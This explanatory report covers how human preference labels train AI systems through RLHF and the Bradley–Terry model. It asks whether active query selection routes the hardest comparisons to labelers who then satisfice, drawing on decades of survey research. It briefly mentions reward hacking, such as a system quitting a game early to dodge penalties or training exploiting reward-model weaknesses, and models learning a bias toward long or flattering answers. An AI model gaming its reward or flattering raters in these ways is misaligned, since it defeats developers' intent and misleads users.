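# Do people label the most informative comparisons worst? Shortcut answers, question difficulty and error in human feedback for AI

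## How do human comparisons train an AI system?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text in reply to a prompt. People look at two outputs and say which is better. A second model learns from many such choices to score outputs, and the developer then trains the language model to write text that scores well.

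AI systems are trained on human comparisons partly because hand-written formulas for good behaviour often go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which a system earned a high score without doing the task, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid penalties. Training on demonstrations requires someone who can do the task well, and a system that copies people struggles to outdo them. Comparisons require less skill, since most of us can tell a good poem from a bad one long before we can write a good one. Two research groups independently came up with the idea of learning from such comparisons in 2011, years before chatbots made it famous.

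### One query from start to finish

*On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture by Lambert, compares two poems written by language models. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o received the same prompt: "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One poem was in neat rhyming couplets. The other rhymed more loosely and joked about the goldfish's three-second memory. Showing someone the two poems side by side and asking which is better is a preference query. The person who answers is a labeler (some papers say annotator or rater).

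Labelers often answer on a graded scale. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, that forces the labeler to lean one way. For training, developers then generally discard the grades and keep only which output won, so a labeler who was torn leaves the same record as one who was certain. Because the label is relative, it also marks one output as better even when both are wrong.

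The label also doesn't record how the labeler chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its title with Lambert's book, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The labeler preferred the second answer, which was also much longer. Someone who follows South African politics and someone who always picks the longer answer would have given the same label.

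The developer uses a large set of labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, an estimate of how good the output is. The developer usually starts with an existing language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that gives a score. Fitting adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs that labelers chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The goldfish label raises one poem's score and lowers the other's. Because the reward model works from features of the text, not a list of poems, the label also shifts the scores of similar poems. This makes the method affordable, since the reward model can score outputs that no person has read, but it also means a wrong label can do harm well beyond its own pair.

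In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the language model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, training may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving the answers, a failure called reward hacking. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the labels, a technique called direct preference optimization. Both methods rely on the same assumption about how people choose.

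### The Bradley–Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Suppose that every output has some true quality, by the standard that the developer asks the labeler to apply. The value gap is the difference in true quality between the two outputs in a query. Under the model, the chance that a labeler prefers A to B depends on this gap and on nothing else:

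P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

With a gap of 0, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is 1/2, or 50%. With a gap of 0.5, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/1.61 gives 62%. With a gap of 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the chance rises to 82%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every output's score changes none of the probabilities, and a reward score has no meaning on its own.

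Fitting a reward model uses this formula in reverse, to infer score gaps from choices. If labelers pick A over B 82% of the time, the gap that best explains their choices is 1.5. Most pairs get only one label or a few, so the reward model has to pool what it learns across pairs. Training does this by adjusting the scores to reduce the total penalty across all labels. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores gave it. When the scores put the gap at 1.5, a label for the higher-scoring output adds 0.20 to the total, and a label for the lower-scoring one adds 1.70, about eight times as much.

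The model thus allows for frequent disagreement. On a pair with a gap of 0.5, about 38% of labels should go to the worse output even if every labeler does the job properly. Developers don't need to fix these errors, which are informative because their frequency shows that the pair was close.

The formula leaves out effort. It predicts an 82% majority both for two short poems with a gap of 1.5 and for two long research reports with the same gap, although the reports take far longer to judge. Suppose labelers read the poems but skim the reports. If they then answer at random, their labels for the reports will split 50–50, and a reward model trained with the formula will treat the reports as equally good. If they choose the longer report instead, the labels will look decisive, and the reward model will learn to score longer reports higher. In either case, the developer could not tell from that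 pair's labels whether the labelers had read the reports carefully.

Statisticians have loosened the assumption somewhat. Liu and colleagues describe versions in which each labeler has a reliability number that multiplies the gap. For the pair with a gap of 1.5, a labeler with a reliability of 0.5 would pick the better output 68% of the time instead of 82%. These versions account for some people being more careful than others, but not for one person being careful on some queries and careless on others, which is the case that matters here. Liu and colleagues themselves call a single fixed number per person restrictive. Some recent models let reliability vary with the type of prompt, but the standard pipeline does not.

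### What an agreement rate measures

Nobody can observe the true value gap, so developers usually check label quality by measuring the agreement rate, which is how often two people, or one person on two occasions, give the same label to the same query. OpenAI used it to choose labelers for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model and a landmark for the method. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection.

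Low agreement between labelers may mean that they are careless or that the pairs are close, and the agreement rate alone cannot show which. Two labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and answer independently will agree about 70% of the time on a pair with a gap of 1.5, because both choose the better output with probability 0.82 × 0.82 and both choose the worse one with probability 0.18 × 0.18. At a gap of 0.5 they agree 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing. To reach 75% they need a gap of nearly 1.8. High agreement doesn't show that labelers are choosing the better output either, since two people who always choose the longer output will agree on every query in which the lengths differ.

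### Where people still do the labeling

AI judges now do much of this work, partly because they are cheaper. These are language models that receive the same query and choose the better response. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more in 2026, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than one cent.

The large developers still use people to compare answers. In the September 2026 system card for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers it engages through data platforms. Google (2026) also includes human-preference data in a summary of the training data for its Gemini models. Companies also collect choices from their own users by showing them two answers during an ordinary chat and asking which is better. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories have not made public how they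 divide the labeling between people and machines, and no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Most of the evidence on how labelers behave must therefore come from research projects, which may not resemble what happens inside the companies.

Some of those projects are recent. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains AI agents to handle private information properly, using judgments from two to six people on each training prompt. The median is two, which leaves no majority when they disagree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people compared pairs of research reports. They could not call a tie and had to write down the main reason for each choice. Human judgments are also used to check AI judgments. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*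 (2026) compares the majority vote of three people with that of four AI judges on 150 pairs of answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), several of the benchmarks for testing reward models treat a human majority vote as the correct answer.

Lambert offers a rule of thumb: human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. More data can make up for shortcut answers only if those answers add noise without bias. The same book warns that human labels can pass on biases to a model, such as a preference for long answers and flattery, which more labels of the same kind will not remove. Lambert also reviews work in which the best results came from sending the challenging items to people and most of the rest to AI judges. Where developers do this, the queries that reach people are already harder than average.

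### Why developers choose their queries

A language model can produce pairs of outputs very cheaply, but people can label only a small share of them. Lambert says that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 over six weeks, and that a good part of the early batches is thrown away. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) is about how to spend such a budget when preference labels are the only source of information about what people value.

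Labeling pairs at random wastes money on questions whose answers are already predictable. Active query selection instead uses an algorithm to search for the pairs likely to teach the reward model the most. If the model scores one output 4 points above the other, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% chance that the label will agree, so the developer pays several dollars to learn almost nothing. If the predicted chance is 50%, either answer will change the scores. Liu and colleagues also require the two outputs to differ strongly in the features from which the model computes its scores, because comparing near-copies teaches little even when the outcome is uncertain.

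The calculation takes for granted that the labeler will bring the same care to these pairs as to any others. Yet a pair on which the reward model is undecided may well be one that a person finds hard too. The person may then do the extra work. Or the person may satisfice, the survey researchers' word for settling on an answer that seems good enough. In that case the developer has spent the budget on the queries that people answer worst. Whether this really happens depends on three questions, and a "yes" to one of them does not settle the others:

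1. Are hard queries answered worse? A hard query here is one that takes a lot of mental work or knowledge to answer well. More disagreement on such queries is not enough to show it, since close pairs produce disagreement among careful labelers as well.
2. Are informative queries hard? A reward model can be undecided about something that any person sees at a glance, such as a joke that falls flat, and then the most useful query is also an easy one.
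3. Does the overlap damage what the reward model learns? Random answers to hard queries may merely slow the learning down, so that the developer needs more labels. Answers that lean toward length, or toward whichever output comes first, would teach the reward model something false, and the language model would then train on it.

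## What has survey research found about hard questions and shortcut answers?

Survey researchers have studied shortcut answers for decades, mostly in polls about politics and values. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, write that an interview can require people to recall how often they saw a doctor last year, then give thoughtful opinions on one controversial issue after another, for little apparent reward. Some people enjoy this or want to help, but Krosnick and Alwin suspect that many get tired of it early in the interview.

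The idea of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people usually don't hold out for the best solution but settle for one that is good enough, because looking further takes effort. Psychologist Jon Krosnick and sociologist Duane Alwin applied the idea to surveys in 1987. In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991), Krosnick developed it into a theory that some people satisfice when finding the best answer to a question would take a lot of mental effort.

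### How people cut an answer short

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four steps in fully answering a survey question. A person understands the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and reports it as one of the available answers. A preference query takes the same steps. For the two answers about the president of South Africa, a labeler has to understand what the instructions mean by "better", recall or look up who the president is, weigh the correct name against everything else in the two answers, and select one.

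Weak satisficing means going through all four steps carelessly. The labeler might read the first answer, find it plausible, and only glance at the second. Strong satisficing means skipping retrieval and judgment altogether. The labeler sees that the question requires a click on one side or the other and picks a side without weighing the answers.

Krosnick named three causes: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. He thought it likely that they multiply each other's effects. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a systematic review of the research, write the theory as a ratio:

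tendency to satisfice = (a1 × task difficulty) / (a2 × ability × a3 × motivation)

The three a's are weights. The result is written as a probability in the original formula, but it can exceed 1, so it is better read as a tendency.

A made-up example shows the effect of multiplying the causes. All the weights are 1, and one labeler scores 2 for both ability and motivation, while another scores 1 for both. When task difficulty rises from 2 to 4, the first labeler's tendency to take shortcuts rises from 0.5 to 1, and the second's rises from 2 to 4. The increase is four times as large for the second labeler, whereas it would be the same for both if the causes were simply added.

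If the causes of shortcut answers multiply one another's effects, an active query selection algorithm that picks harder queries may do little harm with experts who care about the result but a lot of harm with tired people who don't know the subject. An average over all labelers would hide this difference.

### Which shortcuts fit a two-way comparison

Krosnick listed the response patterns that satisficing should produce in questionnaires. Only some of them apply to a query with two outputs.

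| Shortcut in a survey | Form | In a two-way comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Weak | Possible: the labeler favours the output they read first |
| Agreeing with whatever the question asserts | Weak | Only if the question is "Is A better than B?" and not "Which is better?" |
| Choosing to keep things as they are | Strong | No clear equivalent |
| Giving every item the same rating | Strong | Only on a graded scale, for instance "slightly better" every time |
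| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Only if the labeler may skip the query or call a tie |
| Picking at random | Strong | Possible |

When labelers have to choose one output, the shortcuts on the list that still apply are mainly choosing by position and picking at random. The list doesn't include choosing the longer output, probably because the options in a survey question are usually a few words each and don't differ much in length. Choosing by length would fit Krosnick's description of weak satisficing, since the labeler does make a judgment but bases it on one convenient feature. We can't learn from survey research how common it is.

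Position and length are both directional shortcuts, meaning that their errors favor a visible feature. If the developer shuffles which output comes first, the errors from position cancel out across many queries, but the errors from length do not. Each position error is still an error, even when the errors cancel out overall.

### What happens when the order of the options changes

Choosing by position is the easiest of these shortcuts to study. Researchers ask two groups the same question with the options in opposite orders, and any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance must come from the order.

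Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, tested whether the order of answers affects people's choices, using the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults. In 1984, interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities of a child, such as honesty and good manners, and asked for the three most desirable. The analysis covers 905 people who saw the standard order and 446 who saw the reverse. "Honest" came third on the standard card, and 65.7% of people chose it, compared with 48.4% when the order was reversed. When "good manners" moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the share of people choosing it fell from 26.4% to 10.1%, and it dropped from fifth to eleventh in popularity.

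The effect of order was larger among people who had at most a high school education and scored six or lower out of ten on a vocabulary test. In this group, order significantly changed the results for all six of the qualities at the two ends of the list, compared with only one of the six among people with some college education and higher scores. The different sizes of the groups explain some of that contrast, but for four of the six qualities the shifts were also clearly larger in the first group.

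Krosnick and Alwin read this as support for satisficing, since people who find it harder to pick the best option should settle sooner for an acceptable one. But the experiment varied the order of the 13 qualities and not the difficulty of the question, so the evidence is about ability. The assignment to the two orders also wasn't fully random, as the people who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

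They also give two other reasons why people might favor early options. The first items on a list can set the standard by which people judge the rest, and people may think harder about early items because their minds are not yet cluttered. Neither explanation assumes that people are saving effort. A recurring problem in this research is that other theories predict the same pattern as satisficing.

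Krosnick and Alwin expected people to take the first acceptable option most often when the list is long and when several options seem "highly and nearly equally suitable". Two good AI outputs of nearly equal value would meet the second condition. The 1984 data did not test that condition, because nobody varied how close the options were.

A list of 13 qualities is also very different from a choice between two outputs. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) is much closer to that choice. It combined 548 experiments on response order from telephone polls that Gallup ran between 1995 and 2000. Every question had two options, such as whether unemployment or crime was the more important problem, and each experiment had 853 people on average. On the phone, people tend to favor the last option because it is the one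 they can still think about when the interviewer stops talking.

The effect was small. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points by coming last instead of first. About 19% of the experiments showed a statistically significant shift towards the last option, and 2% showed one towards the first.

Questions with harder wording had larger shifts. Holbrook and colleagues scored each question from 0 to 1 based on the number of sentences and the length of its sentences and words. An increase of 0.1 was associated with a shift about 1.8 points larger. Shifts were also about 1.9 points larger for questions whose options were full sentences than for those with one-word options.

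These results also support the idea that the effects of difficulty and ability multiply. The effect of hard wording was strong among people who had not finished high school, a little weaker among high school graduates who had not gone to college, and close to zero among people with at least some college. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as the first support for that interaction in research on order effects.

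However, only the order in which people heard the options was randomized, not Gallup's wording, so wordy questions may differ from short ones in other ways. For example, they may cover subjects on which fewer people have a settled view. Wording also mainly affects the first of the four steps. "Which is better?" is a very simple question, but it can be hard to answer about two long research reports because of the knowledge and judgment required.

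The shift also grew with fatigue, by about 0.03 points for each earlier question in the interview, or 1.5 points over 50 questions. Among the 285 experiments that came after 20 questions or fewer, the number of earlier questions made no detectable difference. A labeler can easily answer more than 20 queries in a sitting.

An average shift of 2.19 points is what we would see if about 2 people in 100 always chose the last option. Suppose that a share *s* of people ignore the content and always choose the last option, while a proportion *p* of everyone else chooses option A in either order. Option A's total share is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*p* when it comes last and (1 − *s*)*p* when it comes first, a difference of *s*.

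Order experiments detect shortcuts that favor one position but miss random picking, so the total share of shortcut answers could be higher than 2%. Suppose another 10% of people pick at random. Half of them choose A in either order, which adds 5 points to A's share in both versions and leaves the difference unchanged.

### People who give everything the same rating

Krosnick and Alwin's *Satisficing* examines a shortcut that is easier to detect. In the 1980 General Social Survey, 468 people rated the same 13 qualities one by one on a five-point scale of importance. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 11% gave the same rating to all but one or two.

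People with more education varied their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.25. The results for motivation didn't match the theory's prediction. Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to take more care over a question about children, but parents' ratings varied no more than other people's, and on a second measure they varied less.

All of this evidence is correlational. Everyone had the same task, and some people who rated all the qualities "extremely important" may have meant it. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that true preferences could explain part of the pattern and that they can only speculate about how much.

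Earlier studies, in which people had to rank the qualities they valued in a child, had found that those who value independence tend to put less weight on obedience. When people rated the qualities instead, this link nearly disappeared, with a correlation of −0.12. Krosnick and Alwin then removed the people who had given every quality the same rating, followed by those who had come close, and the correlation strengthened step by step to −0.47. A minority of careless answers seems to have hidden a real relationship in the full data.

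However, it can be hard to tell which answers are careless. Krosnick and Alwin retell a case from the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in which people said whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations were really working for peace with Israel. When the survey did not offer "no opinion" as an answer, people who trusted one side usually trusted the other. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, the link dropped to zero among those who said they did. Perhaps people without opinions had been making up answers. But "no opinion" is also a quick way out for someone who has an opinion and doesn't want to work it out, as a tie can be for a labeler.

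### Experiments that change the difficulty

To show that difficulty causes shortcuts, researchers have to assign the harder task at random. Hamby and Taylor did this in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* (2016). They recruited university students and members of a website that pays people to take surveys, and randomly assigned them to questionnaire formats that presumably differed in difficulty. They predicted that difficulty, motivation and ability would all affect satisficing, and reported effects of difficulty and motivation. Of the individual studies discussed here, this one supports the causal claim most directly. That support depends on the formats differing in difficulty and not in something else that matters, such as how boring they were.

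Hamby and Taylor also examined how satisficing affects the usual checks on data quality. People who took more shortcuts in the first part of the study gave answers in the second part that looked better on two of these checks. These were internal consistency (how closely a person's answers to questions on the same subject fit together) and convergent validity (how strongly two measures of the same thing correlate). This part of the result is an association, since nobody can assign people at random to take shortcuts.

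A person who ticks "agree" beside every statement in a questionnaire about shyness looks perfectly consistent if agreeing always indicates shyness. But if the same person also ticks "agree" throughout a questionnaire about ambition, the two traits start to look related. Hamby and Taylor also found that satisficing was associated with worse discriminant validity, which is the degree to which measures of different things are distinct from each other.

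Random picking would have lowered consistency, so the shortcuts in this study were probably mostly systematic, like those of labelers who agree because they all pick the longer output.

Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, varied how familiar people were with the questions, which is related to difficulty. In their German online survey, one randomly chosen group answered the same questions on social issues, such as housing and the causes of crime, in all six rounds, while the other group saw them only in the last. In each round, people also received one of two versions of each question at random, which let the researchers measure how many were choosing the first option, agreeing with statements or saying "don't know" because of how the question was set out.

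Kraemer and colleagues found shortcuts in every round, enough to change the results for single questions by 15% or more. The amount did not change as people got used to the questions, regardless of their ability or motivation. Under the theory, shortcuts should decrease if familiarity makes questions easier and increase if it makes people bored. The researchers had allowed for both effects, which could have cancelled out, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory. It does suggest that practice alone will not eliminate shortcuts.

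### How the theory holds up across 141 articles

The broadest evidence comes from a review by Roberts and colleagues, who searched for articles published between 1987 and 2015 that used the idea of satisficing to compare the quality of survey answers. They found 141 with relevant new data, about two thirds of which were experiments in which different groups got different versions of a survey.

Difficulty had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that reported examining it, the highest share of the three causes. The figures were 39 of 57 for motivation and 39 of 64 for ability. These totals do not separate effects in the predicted direction from effects in the opposite one, or show how large the effects were. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find a significant effect.

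These studies use "difficulty" to mean different things. In 23 of the 78 articles, it meant a difference in how the survey was run, such as by phone or on the web. Others compared question formats. Only 10 compared simple judgments with complex ones, which is the closest contrast to judging a short poem versus a long report. Many articles didn't state explicitly whether they were about difficulty, and two reviewers coding the same article agreed on this 73% of the time.

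Support for the claim that the causes multiply is weaker. Of the 64 articles that looked at more than one type of cause, and so could have tested the claim, 32 reported that the causes affected each other. Some of the rest may have tested for this without reporting that they found nothing. The result from the Gallup polls, where hard wording mainly affected people with less education, may not be typical.

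The shortcuts also differ in how well they follow the theory. For order effects, 22 of 33 articles reported a result in the predicted direction and 6 reported one in the opposite direction. For "don't know" answers, the counts were 24 and 8 out of 38. Results were much more mixed for giving everything the same rating (15 and 12 out of 37) and for agreeing with statements (8 and 6 out of 24). If all four shortcuts came from the same habit of saving effort, they should respond to the same conditions. Roberts and colleagues suggest that some have other causes as well. For example, people in some cultures are more likely to agree with a statement whether or not they have thought about it.

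The mixed results on agreeing and on identical ratings matter less for two-way comparisons, because a forced choice rules out both. Order effects and random picking are still possible. There is fair evidence for order effects, which are among the better supported patterns, and developers can largely neutralise them by shuffling the outputs. Random picking would pull every majority towards 50–50, but only 2 of the 141 articles studied it. A random answer looks the same as a considered one, so researchers need repeated questions, questions with known answers or a statistical model to detect it, and few of these studies tried.

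Roberts and colleagues also complain that very few researchers measured satisficing directly, for instance by asking people how much effort they had made. Most treated the patterns the theory predicts as a sign of satisficing. When those patterns did not appear, they usually concluded that people were not satisficing in that survey, and seldom that the theory might be wrong. This makes the theory look better supported than it is.

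Some demanding questions get better answers. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from surveys that interviewed the same people three times. Questions with more answer options tended to be more reliable. Choosing among seven options takes more thought than choosing between two, but it also lets people give an answer that fits what they think. Whether extra mental work leads to worse answers can therefore depend on what the work is for.

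Ambivalence, rather than satisficing, could explain why answers change so easily. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that many people give different answers when asked the same question again. They argue that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. This could produce an order effect even in people who aren't trying to save effort, if the last option they hear brings to mind reasons in its favour. Asking people to try harder might then change their answers without making them more stable. Similarly, a labeler comparing two outputs with different strengths could read both carefully each time and still choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

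## What makes a comparison hard, and when is the answer an error?

Research on survey satisficing used "difficulty" for anything from long sentences to complex judgments. A preference query can be hard for at least four reasons: the value gap is small, each output is better in a different way, the outputs take a lot of work to check, or the labeler has no settled view of what would be better. The Bradley–Terry model includes only the value gap.

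### Small gaps and trade-offs

Suppose one of two short poems about a goldfish has a slightly better last line, and the value gap between the poems is 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a careful labeler picks the better poem 52.5% of the time. This comparison is hard to get right but takes little work, because anyone can read both poems in a minute and see that they are about equally good.

Trade-offs take more thought. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together, and one answer is accurate but curt while the other is warm but vague. The labeler sees the difference immediately but has to decide how to weigh accuracy against warmth. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in two public datasets of comparisons about safety. They had GPT-4o judge each pair by 21 principles about being helpful and avoiding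 harm. In 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different answers.

Trade-offs make choices less reliable even when the value gap stays the same, as the economists Shubatt and Yang (2024) found in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*. They measure how easy a comparison is with a ratio:

ease of comparison = overall value difference / sum of the value differences on each feature

Every difference counts as positive. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature, and it approaches 0 when large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel out. Three phone plans from the paper illustrate this. The last column assumes a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes of data a month.

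| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11.00 | $3.45 | $50.16 |
| B | $32.00 | $1.60 | $50.16 |
| C | $10.95 | $4.45 | $61.46 |

Plans A and B are both $11.30 cheaper than plan C. Plan A has much cheaper data than C and a fee only five cents higher, so its ratio is 0.99. Plan B saves $32.35 on data but its fees are $21.05 higher, so its ratio is 11.30/53.40, or 0.21.

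In the experiment, people chose plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and answered some of the questions twice. They changed their answer about 5% of the time when one plan was better in almost every way, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were strongest. This pattern held when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost. People also took longer over the harder choices, so rushing is unlikely to explain the extra inconsistency, and worse answers to hard questions don't prove satisficing.

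### Outputs that are costly to check

Suppose a labeler compares two equally well-written ten-page proofs of the same theorem. One is correct, but the other has a step on page six that assumes something false, and the rest of the proof depends on that step. If the instructions are to prefer correct proofs, the gap in value between them is large, but a labeler who reads quickly will see two equally good proofs.

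This would be one of the easiest comparisons possible by Shubatt and Yang's measure, because the correct proof is better in one respect and worse in none. They acknowledge that their measure does not account for how easy such an advantage is to see.

Even experts find proofs hard to grade. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of how well language models prove results in graph theory, two of the expert graders agreed only moderately. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions. It reports that the automatic grader may catch details the experts overlooked, but that it also missed some high-level logical errors. Neat presentation can also hide a mistake. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an AI grader sometimes gave high scores to proofs that had all the expected parts but whose central claim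 was false. These studies don't show how often people would choose the flawed proof in a pair.

### What a wrong label costs

A wrong label on the poems matters much less than a wrong label on the proofs. We can compare the two by multiplying the chance of picking the worse output by the value gap, which gives the average value lost per label. Suppose the gap between the proofs is 4.

| | Poems (gap 0.1) | Proofs (gap 4) |
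|---|---|---|
| Careful labeler picks the worse one | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| Average value lost | 0.048 | 0.07 |
| Guessing labeler picks the worse one | 50% | 50% |
| Average value lost | 0.05 | 2 |

Guessing adds almost nothing to the loss on the poems but more than 1.9 on the proofs. If the guesses split evenly, fitting the reward model to them sets both gaps to 0, which is nearly right for the poems but badly wrong for the proofs.

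### Answers from people with no opinion

Sometimes the labeler has never decided what they want. Suppose a user asks whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one answer takes a side while the other stays neutral. The labeler may never have thought about whether chatbots should give opinions on celebrities. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a person in the PRISM data who scored the same neutral answer to this question 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the labeler has in mind at the time.

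In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse described "non-attitudes", an extreme version of this in which people with no opinion give one anyway, for instance to avoid looking ignorant. He used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

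Converse proposed that people either have a firm view and keep it, or have none and answer at random. If so, a match rate of 13 in 20 means that 70% of people answered at random. Half of them (35% of everyone) matched by luck, and the 30% with firm views account for the other matches. The model also implies that anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second answer should not help to predict their third. Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, that the model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, and less well for the others.

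Other researchers blamed the questions, and Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague wording. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* reports that about 25% of people give a different answer when asked an identical two-way question again. *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics* concludes that people have stable preferences but make errors in reporting them, mostly because of how human minds work and not because of bad questions. Freeder, Lenz and Turney write in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* that researchers still don't agree on how many citizens have meaningful views about policy.

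People do answer questions about things they cannot have an opinion on. Smith describes a survey in the Cincinnati area in which 33% of people took sides on a law that the researchers had made up. But such answers are often not random. Another survey asked about the Monetary Control Act, an obscure law about bank regulations. Many people apparently guessed from its name that it would fight inflation and supported it for that reason. A labeler who knows nothing about a subject may likewise go by any clues in the outputs.

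### When does a label count as an error?

A feedback error is a label that differs from the one the same labeler would give after careful, informed thought. The standard is the labeler's own judgment, not the majority's, because careful people can disagree.

Much disagreement over AI outputs seems to be of this kind. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of outputs that had divided labelers in two datasets, and found that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Mistakes in the outputs played a part in 14% of the cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons by reading the pairs themselves, so they could not have distinguished a labeler who wanted more detail from one who chose the longer answer to save time.

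*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring feedback error, though not on AI outputs. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One person had labelled the second statement as implied, another as contradicted, and two as neither. On review, the people who had chosen "implied" and "contradicted" both rejected their own reasons.

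People stood by 89% of their labels and reasons, but 38% of the sentence pairs had at least one label that everyone who chose it had stopped defending. Even without those labels, each pair had an average of 1.5 different labels, so careful people still disagreed. The error rate may be unusually high because Weber-Genzel and colleagues used sentence pairs that people had already disagreed about. Some of the four may also have changed their minds because someone else's reason persuaded them, not because they had been careless.

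The definition is hard to apply when tastes change. A labeler who prefers short answers in March and long ones in June made no error in March, so each label should be compared with what the labeler would have chosen after careful thought at the time. This is hard to check because, as Zaller and Feldman point out, two interviews are not enough to tell a real change of attitude from random fluctuation. On a near-tie, careful thought may lead to either answer. No single label is then wrong, and we can only compare how often the labeler picks A with how often they would after careful thought.

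The definition doesn't work for non-attitudes, because the labeler has no considered judgment to depart from. Asking them to think harder may create an opinion instead of revealing one.

It also misses errors that come from misunderstanding the task. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can apply their readings carefully and never make a feedback error, even if the developer meant something else. And "informed" has no obvious limit. A labeler given an extra hour might still miss the false step in the proof, but would surely see it if a specialist pointed it out.

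Buyl and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using an outside standard. When their principles do not conflict on a pair, they call a label that goes against those principles arbitrary. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, 28.9% of the labels on such pairs were arbitrary. But GPT-4o decided what the principles implied, and the labelers had not worked from that list. The labeler's own judgment is a better standard when there is a correct answer that takes work to find, as with the proofs.

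### Can a statistical model separate the causes?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply the survey researchers' idea of measurement error to labeling. They divide error into item difficulty, which affects everyone; a labeler's stable tendencies, such as a lack of expertise; and situational noise, such as tiredness or distraction. Their basic model adds these together:

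score for labeling correctly = true value + item difficulty + labeler tendency + situational noise

An S-shaped curve like the Bradley–Terry one then turns the score into a probability. In satisficing theory, difficulty does more harm when people put in less effort, so it matters whether the model allows for this. Suppose a fresh labeler scores 4 on an easy query, a hard query lowers the score by 2, and tiredness lowers it by 1.

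| | Easy query | Hard query |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labeler | 98% correct | 88% correct |
| Tired labeler | 95% correct | 73% correct |

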